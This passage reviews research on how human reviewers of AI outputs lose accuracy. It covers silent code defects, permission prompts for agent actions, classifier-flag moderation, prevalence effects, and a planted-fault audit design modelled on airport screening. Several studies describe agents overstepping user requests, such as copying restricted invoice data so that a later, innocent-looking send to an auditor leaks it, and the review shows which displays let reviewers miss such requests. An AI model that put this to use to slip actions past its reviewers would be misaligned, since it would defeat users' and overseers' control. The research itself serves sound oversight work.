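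People resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the supplied checks, so few of the misses were strictly lapses in checking. More often, they checked the wrong things. In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have. In five other cases, people ran a test that exposed the defect but did not recognise what the result meant.

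Signal detection theory describes this kind of search poorly. A person who never runs the right test has no evidence to compare with her threshold, however suspicious she is, and she may not realise it. People rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to resolve. Better displays do not necessarily help, since *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new display of an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

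People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Fading suspicion does not fully explain this gap. People resolved about 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure, so if the extra suspicion had just worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 40%, not dropped to 9%. The 9% comes from only six people, and task difficulty varied widely, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after adjustment for difficulty, but the researchers call it suggestive.

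People improved over the whole session, resolving 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They were no more likely to do extra checks the second time, but they recognised more of the defects. They may have learned what to test for, which would raise their sensitivity. They may also have become readier to believe that something was wrong. Counting how often people suspected or changed the correct functions could help to separate these explanations.

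### Counting both kinds of error

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both error rates for permission prompts. In one condition, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of a simulated assistant's 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People blocked 59.6% of these and refused 5.9% of the actions that the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.66.

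These people blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did even early in a session. They also had an easier task, because seven of the 18 actions overstepped the request and the prompts described every action in plain language. Their misses were not always mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have welcomed.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much depends on what the prompt shows. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the final request cannot recognise the problem.

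The researchers assigned 80 people to four displays, 20 to each. The first showed a short description of the requested action. The second added its exact details, and the third also included the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. The fourth rearranged the facts from the third and stated the combined consequence of the steps. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions. The counts are enough to calculate d′ and c for each display.

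| Display | Unsafe requests refused (of 120) | Legitimate requests refused (of 120) | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 54 | 10 | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 68 | 12 | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Instructions and full log | 81 | 15 | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| Stated consequence | 91 | 17 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

People with fuller displays had higher sensitivity and lower thresholds. Between the first display and the last, the hit rate rose from 45% to 76%. The change in threshold alone would have raised it to about 67%, and the change in sensitivity alone to about 55%. The displays were meant to help people understand the requests, but more of the gain seems to have come from a greater readiness to refuse. Seeing the user's restriction beside the request may have reminded people that they could refuse.

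These estimates are rough, with only 20 people per display. The difference in d′ between the first and last displays could be due to chance, even if every decision is treated as independent, which overstates the precision. The difference in c is less likely to be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues focus on the last two displays, which contained the same facts. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests when the display stated the consequence, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

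Half of the requests were unsafe, so people had good reason to be suspicious. Their thresholds would probably be higher in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rare. The researchers recorded the order of the requests but did not report whether decisions changed over the sequence, and 12 decisions are too few to learn much about drift.

### Asking less often

If reviewers get worse with every prompt, an agent that shows fewer prompts could be safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this idea in a simulation. A program gave each of 125 agent actions a risk score, and those above a cut-off went to a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer caught a dangerous action depended on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

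r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With C at 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. With C at 50, the best policy was to send the riskiest 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

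This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. Nobody has fitted the curve to data from real reviewers, and it looks too optimistic for Anthropic's testers. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never catches less than 20% of dangerous actions, whereas the testers blocked only about 17% early in a session. If reviewers miss that many dangerous actions from the start, showing them fewer prompts can prevent only a little harm.

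The curve also doesn't show why the reviewer gets worse. Showing fewer prompts might reduce lapses by giving the reviewer less to read. If the omitted prompts are mainly for harmless actions, a larger share of the remaining ones will also be for dangerous actions, which should lower the reviewer's threshold. Either effect would support Turan's advice, but only the first involves fatigue.

Two other groups in Yan's experiment saw fewer prompts, but neither blocked a larger share of the actions that overstepped. For one group of 44 people, a language model approved eight of the 18 actions and left ten for them to judge, including all seven that overstepped. They blocked 54% of those seven, compared with 60% among people who judged every action. The other group, of 35 people, set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things, and then saw about 11 prompts each. Most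 of their rules required the assistant to ask for approval. When it asked, they approved 67% of the actions that overstepped, compared with 40% among people who judged every action. The difference was partly because people who had banned a category never saw its prompts, so more permissive people answered them. But even with the automatic refusals included, this group blocked only 40% of the actions that overstepped. These results don't rule out fatigue in longer sessions, because people who judged every action made just 18 decisions in a little over two minutes.

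## Content moderators working from classifier flags

Content moderators make quick decisions all day, like developers answering permission prompts, but the faults moderators look for are harder to define. Almost any developer would call a command that wipes a disk dangerous, whereas people disagree far more about whether a joke is hateful.

Social media companies use classifiers, AI systems that sort posts into categories, to find content that may break their rules. When a classifier or a user flags a post, a moderator decides what to do with it. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that they routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or less than 20 seconds for each. The researchers' summary, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*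 (2025), adds that they had to keep up with constantly changing policies and reach at least 95% accuracy.

### Upholding and overturning

The AI output under review is the flag, so a faulty output is a flag on a harmless post. The moderator objects to it by overturning it. Her decision has one of four outcomes:

- a hit, when she overturns a wrong flag and the harmless post stays up;
- a miss, when she upholds a wrong flag and removes a harmless post;
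- a false alarm, when she overturns a correct flag and leaves a harmful post up;
- a correct approval, when she upholds a correct flag and removes a harmful post.

A moderator with a high threshold for overturning flags accepts most of the classifier's flags and removes many posts. User flags are not AI outputs, but reviewing them has the same four possible outcomes.

Real queues offer moderators more than two choices. Chatterjee and colleagues watched one moderator work by screen share. She needed four steps to make a post less visible but only two to remove it, so she left the posts marked for reduced visibility to others. If moderators can pick the quick cases, their accuracy may rise because their work is easier, and whoever reviews the remaining posts will look less accurate. According to the University of Queensland, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove posts marked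 for reduced visibility altogether.

Moderators also followed the software's cues mechanically when time was short. One had instructions to leave no highlighted words on a profile, and she removed them without considering their context. She was doing what her supervisor wanted, so more breaks would not have changed this, though upholding flags this way would look like a lapse in the records.

### What the records of a shift leave out

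Moderators who see only flagged posts can't tell what the classifier missed. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 posts are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of the harmful posts and 1% of the harmless ones. The moderators get 1,800 harmful posts and 980 harmless ones. The other 200 harmful posts never reach them, so those posts would stay up even if the moderators made no mistakes. To estimate how many harmful posts the classifier missed, somebody has to check a random sample of unflagged posts, of which only about one in 500 is harmful.

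An accuracy score can also hide a change in the moderator. The table shows an invented shift with 1,500 flags, 1,200 correct and 300 wrong. The moderator starts exactly at the 95% target.

| Case | Harmless posts removed (of 300) | Harmful posts left up (of 1,200) | Flags upheld | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 | 45 | 1,185 | 95.0% | 3.06 | 0.25 |
| Later, broader idea of harm | 65 | 14 | 1,251 | 94.7% | 3.06 | 0.75 |
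| Later, narrower idea of harm | 11 | 120 | 1,091 | 91.3% | 3.06 | −0.25 |
| Later, lower sensitivity, same c | 51 | 88 | 1,163 | 90.7% | 2.40 | 0.25 |
| Later, a fifth upheld unread | 84 | 36 | 1,248 | 92.0% | 2.46 | 0.65 |

If a moderator starts to count milder posts as harmful, she removes more than twice as many harmless posts as before, but her accuracy hardly changes because she also leaves fewer harmful ones up. She upholds almost the same number of flags as she would if she had stopped reading a fifth of them. If 95% of the classifier's flags were correct, she could meet the target by upholding every flag unread.

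Appeals reveal only some of the moderator's errors. People have a reason to appeal when their posts are removed, but not when their harmful posts stay up, although whoever reported a post may complain. Successful appeals therefore mostly reflect harmless posts that were removed, and only those whose owners appealed. If the moderator's idea of harm became narrower, she would wrongly remove 11 posts a shift instead of 30, and successful appeals would probably fall too. A manager who relied on appeals would think she had improved, even though the number of harmful posts she left up had risen from 45 to 120.

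### When harmful posts become rarer

What a moderator counts as harmful may depend on what else she has been seeing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some people, who then began calling dots blue that they would not have called blue earlier. The judgments of people who kept seeing the same mix did not change.

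The researchers found the same effect in judgments closer to moderation. When threatening faces became rarer in a series of 800 computer-generated faces, people began to see milder faces as threats. In another experiment, people acted as members of a research ethics board and judged 240 study proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. In the dot experiments, it persisted when they told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they paid people to be consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common. Prevalence-induced concept change is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, which makes people less willing to report rare targets.

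Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* discusses an explanation called range-frequency theory. It assumes that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the mildest and most extreme items they have seen, and partly by how many of those items are milder.

For example, suppose posts range evenly in severity from 0 to 1, and a moderator gives these two considerations equal weight and removes anything that scores above 0.5. A post of severity 0.4 lies 40% of the way along the range and is worse than 40% of the other posts, so it scores 0.4 and stays up. Now suppose only 10% of posts come from the more severe half of the range. The same post is now worse than 72% of the others, so its score rises to 0.56 and she removes it.

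The theory also suggests that the effect should be weaker when the rarer category comes to include more extreme cases. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared under that condition. A moderator who still sees an occasional atrocity might therefore keep a steadier idea of harm. Albrecht and Spektor add that it is unclear whether the change lasts or depends only on recent items, so it could explain drift within a work shift but not over months.

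Moderators are probably influenced by the prevalence of harmful posts in their queue, because the queue is what they see. In the earlier example, 65% of the flagged posts are harmful. If the number of harmful posts fell to 500 in every 100,000, the same classifier would send moderators 450 harmful posts and 995 harmless ones, so only 31% of the queue would be harmful. If the moderators then broadened their idea of harm, they would remove more harmless posts just as wrong flags became more common.

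In these experiments, the signal is the blue dot or the unethical proposal, but for the moderator it is the wrong flag. Swapping signal and noise leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a moderator with a broader idea of harm has a higher threshold for overturning flags. An ideal moderator would lower that threshold when wrong flags became more common, whereas concept change raises it.

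A more accurate classifier would have the opposite effect. More of the queue would be harmful, and moderators might overturn flags on borderline posts that they would once have removed. They would seem to grow more critical of the AI system as it improved. Under the low-prevalence effect, they would instead object less as wrong flags became rarer.

### Which way feedback pushes

A moderator's idea of harm may expand or contract depending on the feedback she gets about her decisions. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged whether dots were blue or purple. In one condition they were told after each answer whether they were right, and in the other they were not. Blue dots made up half of the first 200 trials in each condition and 10% of the next 400. When blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue if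 they got feedback and more if they didn't. Sensitivity (d′) was largely unchanged, so the threshold had moved in opposite directions in the two conditions.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behaviour steady, but that what they monitor depends on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, a person may notice only that she is saying "blue" less often, suspect that she has become too strict, and start saying it more. With feedback, she finds that most of her mistakes are now purple dots that she called blue, so she says it less.

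Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar contrast in visual search. With feedback, people missed more targets when targets were rare. Without feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses but increased false alarms. The study is a conference poster, and its two experiments had different participants.

Moderators fall between these conditions. At 1,500 decisions a shift, they can learn the outcome of only a few, but an accuracy target implies that somebody checks at least some of their work. Lyu and colleagues point out that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback are unknown. A moderator may become reluctant to remove doubtful posts if checkers mostly report harmless posts she removed, and may remove more if they mostly report harmful posts she left up.

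Early training could also affect moderators' thresholds. In Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, people judged rounded and bumpy shapes. When they had feedback first, they kept their strict threshold after the feedback stopped, and their concept of the target did not expand. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people who had just finished a stretch of rare targets with feedback stayed strict through the next 120 images, even though half of those images showed targets.

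That study also reviews earlier experiments and concludes that concept change is less consistent than the low-prevalence effect. Concept change seems most robust when people get no feedback, don't know beforehand how common targets are, and have no clear standard, as with the colour blue. Harmful speech often lacks a clear standard, so concept change is plausible in moderation. But moderators may know roughly how many flags are correct, which should weaken it.

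Better feedback might steady a moderator's threshold without making her better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* describes two experiments with 518 people in total, about half of whom received feedback after each trial. Feedback reduced their bias but did not change their sensitivity.

### Judging the same post twice

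There seems to be very little direct evidence about how moderators' decisions drift. The closest comes from Chatterjee and colleagues, who found that moderators develop a list of "dos and don'ts" over time, and may reduce long guidelines to a few unambiguous violations that they can remember. A moderator who does this ignores some of the evidence in a post, which should lower her sensitivity. But Chatterjee and colleagues relied on interviews and observation, and did not count errors before and after this change.

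Most of the measurements come from annotators, people who label text or images for research or for training AI systems. The simplest test of their consistency is to show them the same item again later. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language-technology research reported such a check. In the paper's own test, 16 people labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. When judging whether posts were offensive, they gave the same answer 74.4% of the time.

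That does not mean that their standards had drifted. Suppose that a person has a settled view of each post but gives the opposite answer 15% of the time, through carelessness or doubt. Her two answers will match with probability

0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.745

so random slips alone could produce the observed rate. The researchers had also chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, which probably made consistency lower than it would be in an ordinary queue. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth* (2021), a small check among five members of a research team, average consistency on toxic text ranged from 86% to 91%.

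Drift requires changes in one direction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how to look for them, although its subject is rhetorical contrasts in research papers. The researchers hid 80 repeats among the items that two annotators labelled. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which gives no sign of drift. But with only seven such changes, the result would have been statistically significant only if all seven had gone the same way.

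The other annotator labelled 5.6% of items from recent papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on a later day, but the rate was flat within each batch. Among the items this annotator labelled twice, only two changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few to show whether the annotator's standard had moved.

Averages can also hide differences in how individuals' accuracy changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines records from 2,571 people who each labelled 200 images of objects. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but some people's accuracy changed considerably within the session. One person improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers chose this person as an example of drift, so the pattern is not typical. Naming objects is also much easier than judging hate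 speech.

None of these studies followed professional moderators for months. Researchers could use the same methods to study moderation, but the existing results are weak evidence about how a moderator changes after a year of 1,500 decisions a day.

### Repeated exposure

Moderators may also become desensitised, reacting less strongly to disturbing material after seeing a lot of it. If this makes violence seem less serious to them, they will leave more harmful posts up, as in the table's row for a narrower idea of harm. But they might feel less upset and still apply the rules exactly as before.

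Research on exposure has often measured distress instead of decisions. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers repeatedly asked people labelling toxic text how the work affected them. In their most negative answers, 30.2% said it harmed their well-being "much more" than similar work without toxic language, and another 32.1% said "a bit more". These answers do not show whether the work also changed how people labelled the text.

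In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) asked people to classify violent, sexual and safe images, some blurred, and measured their accuracy and the emotional impact. Permanent blurring made people less accurate. When people could use the mouse to reveal small parts of a blurred image, they were about as accurate as with unblurred images, and the emotional impact was smaller. Each person judged only nine images, too few to cause desensitisation.

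A company could use the same tool in a longer experiment. It could randomly assign some moderators to see blurred images that they can reveal and others to see ordinary ones, then compare their decisions on identical posts after several months. If exposure changes judgment, the decisions of the moderators who saw ordinary images should change more.

### A new rule or a new standard

A moderator's decisions may change only because the platform's written policy did. Suppose a platform stops banning a certain insult in March. A moderator who upheld nearly every flag on that insult in February and overturns nearly every one in April is following the rules, but would seem to be letting harmful posts through if judged by February's policy. A colleague who keeps upholding the flags looks consistent, but is removing posts that the platform now allows.

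To separate the two kinds of change, auditors can judge a sample of posts under both versions of the policy and select the posts that get the same answer under each. If the moderator's decisions on those posts have also changed, the new wording cannot be the whole explanation. Timing also helps, because a new rule should affect many moderators at about the same time, whereas their own standards are more likely to change gradually and by different amounts.

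Even if the policy text stays the same, a supervisor's informal instruction, like the one about highlighted words, or a redesigned screen may change moderators' answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five ways of presenting the same labelling task and found that the share of tweets labelled as hate speech or offensive language differed among them. A company that redesigned its review screen could mistake the effect for drift among its moderators.

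### Whose judgment counts

Harm, like unfairness, has no agreed standard, so someone has to choose one before anyone can calculate d′. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) found that labels from different English-speaking countries agreed about 79% of the time on average. Randomly formed groups of annotators agreed more often, so individual differences alone don't explain the disagreement between countries. In one phase of *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), women labelled 42.4% of tweets as hateful and men 31.4%. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites earlier work in which African American and LGBTQ raters rated comments as more toxic than a control group did.

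An invented example shows how much this matters. Two panels judge 1,000 flagged posts, and each considers 500 of them harmful. They agree on 790 posts and judge half of those harmful. Only panel A considers 105 of the other 210 harmful, and only panel B considers the remaining 105 harmful. The moderator agrees with the panels on 90% of the 790 and sides with panel A on 80% of the 210.

By panel A's standard, she overturns 88% of wrong flags and 12% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 2.34. By panel B's standard, the figures are 75% and 25%, which gives a d′ of 1.37. If she gradually came to side with panel B on 80% of the disputed posts, her measured sensitivity would fall from 2.34 to 1.37 by panel A's standard and rise from 1.37 to 2.34 by panel B's.

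Checking each person's consistency does not show which disagreements are matters of opinion. Abercrombie and colleagues expected people to be more consistent on subjective items, where they hold different but stable views, than on ambiguous ones. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but they often disagreed, and the final categories did not significantly predict people's consistency.

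A platform can use its own policy team's labels as the standard. Then d′ measures how well a moderator distinguishes posts the team would call violations from posts it would not. This is reasonable, but the team's judgment can drift too. If its members relabel the same posts every few months without seeing their old answers, the platform can check whether their judgment has changed before attributing a change in d′ to the moderator.

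## How to separate the explanations in a working review queue

A company that wants to know why its reviewers catch fewer errors can add outputs it already knows to be faulty or sound to the queue. If a reviewer can't tell which items these are, the company can use her decisions on them to calculate her hit rate and false-alarm rate in ordinary work.

One workable design has six steps:

1. Collect a bank of seeded faults, preferably real mistakes by the AI system, and have experts grade them as subtle, moderate or blatant.
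2. Prepare a lure for each fault, meaning a sound output that looks suspicious. Often this can be the same output with the fault repaired. No reviewer should see both versions.
3. Divide the bank into two sets of equal difficulty. Half of the reviewers get set A in the first period and set B in the second, and the others get them in the opposite order.
4. Insert the items at random times across sessions and months, at a constant rate.
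5. Record each decision, how confident the reviewer was, how long she inspected the item and how far into her session she was.
6. Compare each reviewer with herself. Early and late hours of the same sessions reveal drift within a session, and the same hours in January and June reveal slower drift.

### Planted weapons at airports

Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for more than twenty years. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds stored images of weapons and bombs to the X-rays screeners inspect. For hand luggage, it usually adds a weapon to the image of a passenger's real bag. For checked luggage, which screeners often inspect from another room, it can show a stored image of an entire bag.

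Aviation security rules from the European Union (2023) forbid any sign that a planted image is coming. After the decision, a message tells the screener whether she found or missed a planted image, or raised an alarm when no image had been planted. Only authorised staff may manage the system, which must store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared each screener's hit rate on these images with their results when undercover testers tried to smuggle weapons past them. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing such a test. Performance on planted items can therefore help predict performance on smuggled ones, although the screeners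 caught a smaller share of the smuggled items (79%) than of the planted ones.

The airport had no usable false-alarm rate because rejecting an ordinary bag isn't necessarily a mistake. The screener may have found a forbidden bottle of water.

An older study came closer to the design above. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, tested 74 screeners of checked luggage over 16 months. They combined each of 64 bombs, chosen by police experts, with eight bags of graded difficulty. They also showed every bag without its bomb, which gave them a true false-alarm rate. This rate varied substantially between screeners. Hofer and Schwaninger used the data to check how consistent the screeners' scores were, but researchers could also use an image bank like theirs to study drift.

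### Why the bank has to be fixed

Natural faults are a poor measure of a reviewer's sensitivity over several months because the AI system changes. Suppose it produces 100 faults in January, 50 blatant and 50 subtle. The reviewer catches 95% of the blatant ones and 45% of the subtle ones, for a total of 70, and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs. An update then eliminates 45 of the blatant faults. If she reviews exactly as before, she will catch about 27 of the remaining 55, or about 50%, and her measured d′ will fall from 1.81 to 1.27.

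A fixed bank keeps the difficulty the same, so a fall in d′ has to come from the reviewer. The lures also need to stay the same. If the AI system's sound outputs become more polished, a reviewer whose threshold hasn't moved will still raise fewer false alarms.

A fixed bank eventually goes out of date. After a few model updates, reviewers may recognise an old model's code by its style, and the bank will lack new kinds of fault. The company can then build a second bank and use both for a while to measure how their difficulty differs before retiring the first.

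### Keeping reviewers from learning the bank

Although the bank is fixed, no reviewer should see the same item twice. The average TIP hit rate rose to above 90% over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied. They could not tell how much of the rise came from better screeners and how much from familiar images. Each of the airport's two libraries had about 1,000 images, with four views of each weapon, and an average screener saw 345 planted images every half-year. If the libraries contained different weapons and the airport never replaced any, she would have seen each weapon five or six times over the four years.

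European Union rules require systems that show screeners whole-bag images to reasonably ensure that no screener sees the same image twice within 12 months. A strange bug is probably easier to remember than a suitcase, so reviewers of AI outputs should see each item only once. The same bug copied into ten files should count as one item.

Reviewers may also tell each other about the faults. To check for this, the company can hold back some faults until the last period. If reviewers catch a larger share of the faults their colleagues have already seen than of equally difficult new ones, their colleagues have probably told them what to look for.

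Reviewers can also recognize planted items because they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), professional screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) ran an experiment with 83 screeners and found that weapons at odd angles to the rest of the luggage were easier to spot. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

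That effect is small, but it could grow if reviewers learn what seeded faults look like, and it would then hide a real decline. Before the study begins, the company can ask people who won't take part to pick out the seeded faults from a mixture of seeded and natural ones. If they do no better than chance, the seeded faults are realistic enough.

### The pattern that each cause predicts

Let x be the strength of evidence that a fault of a given grade typically provides, with x = 0 for sound items. The probability that the reviewer flags an item is then

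P(flag) = (1 − λ) × Φ(sx − k)

Here Φ, the reverse of z, turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. The share of items she approves without reading is λ. Her sensitivity relative to January is s, which starts at 1. Her threshold is k, measured from the peak of the curve for sound items because each grade of fault has its own midpoint. The newer watchkeeping experiments used a curve of this kind, with a term for lapses, to separate the causes.

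In the table, subtle, moderate and blatant faults have x values of 1, 2 and 4. For each cause, the change is sized so that the reviewer ends up catching 59% of moderate faults.

| Case | Sound items flagged | Subtle faults flagged | Moderate faults flagged | Blatant faults flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 39% | 76% | nearly 100% |
| June, higher threshold (k up by 0.5) | 4% | 22% | 59% | 99% |
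| June, lower sensitivity (s down to 0.75) | 10% | 30% | 59% | 96% |
| June, more lapses (λ up to 23%) | 8% | 30% | 59% | 77% |

A higher threshold reduces false alarms the most. Lost sensitivity and lapses have nearly the same effect on everything except blatant faults, so a company that plants only moderately difficult faults could easily confuse the two. If the AI system has improved and the reviewer is unchanged, all four percentages stay at their January values while she approves more outputs in the ordinary queue.

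Faults should also appear at different places in the output, so that the company can distinguish reviewers who stop reading early from those who skip whole items.

### From clicks to estimates

To allow for periods without false alarms, the company can add half a count to the number of flags and one to the number of items, in every cell and not only in those with a zero:

corrected rate = (flags + 0.5) / (items + 1)

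With the correction, no false alarms in 100 sound items becomes a rate of 0.5%, and one false alarm becomes 1.5%. The correction makes it possible to calculate d′, but the result is imprecise because a single click changes it by 0.4. Lures help more because they attract enough false alarms to measure, as they did in the experiment with four-legged animals. Each period should also have the same number of sound items, because when there are no false alarms, the corrected d′ rises with the number of sound items.

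Confidence ratings give more information about each decision. The simplest way to collect them is to replace the two buttons with four, so that the reviewer can approve or object and mark either choice "sure" or "unsure". Suppose that in January she objects to 69% of faults and 10% of sound items, and that she is sure of her objection for 38% of faults and 2% of sound items. Each pair of rates is a point on a curve that shows the results she could get with different thresholds at her January sensitivity.

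Suppose by June she objects to only 38% of faults. If she also objects to 2% of sound items, she is still on the January curve and has raised her threshold to where "sure" used to be. If she objects to about 5% of sound items, lapses are the better explanation, because both of her January rates have fallen by the same proportion. If she still objects to 10% or more, she has lost sensitivity. Her idea of "sure" may have changed by June, but that only moves points along the curve.

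### How many items it takes

With n faults and m sound items, the standard error of d′ is the square root of

H(1 − H) / [n φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [m φ(z(F))²]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Take 100 faults and 100 sound items per period, a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The faults contribute 0.017 and the sound items 0.029, so the standard error is about 0.22.

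When two periods are compared, the standard errors of their d′ estimates combine to about 0.31. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual significance level, the true change has to be 2.8 times this combined error, or about 0.86. The reviewer would have to lose nearly half of her starting d′ of 1.81 for the company to have that chance of detecting the loss.

To detect a fall of 0.5 in d′, the company needs about 290 faulty and 290 sound items in each period, or 1,160 items per reviewer. A threshold shift of the same size is easier to detect because the standard error of c is half that of d′. With 100 items of each kind in each period, the test would reliably detect a shift in c of about 0.43 or more.

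Adding sound items is an easy way to gain some precision. With 100 faults and 400 sound items in each period, the smallest detectable fall in d′ shrinks from 0.86 to 0.62, though even an unlimited supply of sound items would only reduce it to 0.52. Lapses need their own calculation because the evidence for them comes mainly from blatant faults. Detecting a rise in lapses from 5% to 15% takes about 140 blatant faults per period.

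In their study of TIP data, Buser and colleagues also arrived at about 100 planted images, but as the number needed to rank screeners roughly, with a reliability of 0.7. As hit rates approached their ceiling, the number needed for the same reliability rose to 189. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended reliability is at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images. Even a reliable ranking does not show whether any one screener has changed.

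Few reviewers can get through 1,160 planted items, so most companies will have to pool data across reviewers. A hierarchical model estimates each reviewer's sensitivity, threshold and lapse rate, treating them as varying around a group average. If 20 reviewers each see 100 faults and 100 sound items per period, and the true changes in their d′ have a standard deviation of 0.3, the company could detect an average fall in d′ of about 0.27.

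The model also pulls each reviewer's estimate toward the group average. If the group's average fall was 0.2 and one reviewer's measured fall was 0.8, the model would estimate her true fall at about 0.5, because some of the 0.8 is probably chance.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) used a model of this type in a four-month study of 22 screeners who worked for up to an hour at a time. Hit rates declined over a session only when bags arrived quickly. Differences between screeners explained about 10% of the variation in hits, while all the measured conditions together, including time on task, explained less than 2%. If an analysis doesn't account for who made each decision, a change in staffing could easily be mistaken for drift.

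The screener study's model had a separate starting level for each screener but the same rate of change for everyone. A study of drift should let that rate vary by screener too. The screener study also lacked a true false-alarm rate.

### When seeding moves the threshold

The main difficulty with this design is that seeding makes faults more common. In Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, changing how often targets appeared shifted professional screeners' threshold. Airports want this shift. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that TIP is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect and to give screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. But none of the TIP studies described here compared screeners with and without planted images, so they do not show how much TIP improves detection of real weapons.

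The effect on someone reviewing AI outputs could be large. Suppose she handles 6,000 outputs in six months, 2% of them faulty, and the company adds 290 seeded faults and 290 sound items, which raises the share of faults in her queue to 6.2%. If her d′ is 1.8 and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, her best threshold falls from 0.88 to 0.23. If she adjusted ideally, her hit rate would rise from 51% to 75%, and the company would measure her as much stricter than she normally is.

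Seeding at a constant rate, starting several weeks before the first measurement, makes the periods more comparable, but it can hide the drift the company is looking for. Suppose the AI system improves until natural faults fall from 5% of outputs to 1%. With the same d′ and costs, the best threshold would rise by 0.92. If seeded faults make up another 5% of the queue throughout, the reviewer sees faults fall only from about 10% to 6%, and the best threshold rises by just 0.30.

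The company can measure this effect by randomly assigning reviewers to different seeding rates, including none. If it also assigns the ordinary outputs at random, each group should receive about the same share of natural faults. If a seeded group then flags more of its ordinary outputs than the unseeded group, the seeding has probably lowered its threshold. The company can also keep each reviewer's seeding rate low by spreading the seeded faults over more reviewers and a longer time.

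Feedback creates a similar problem. Diaz and Hancock, in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, report that telling people their results improves performance on vigilance tasks, for reasons that remain unclear. The experiments with blood cells and coloured dots found that feedback can also determine whether rarity raises or lowers the threshold. A company that wants to measure ordinary reviewing, unlike an airport, should therefore withhold results from reviewers until the last period is over.

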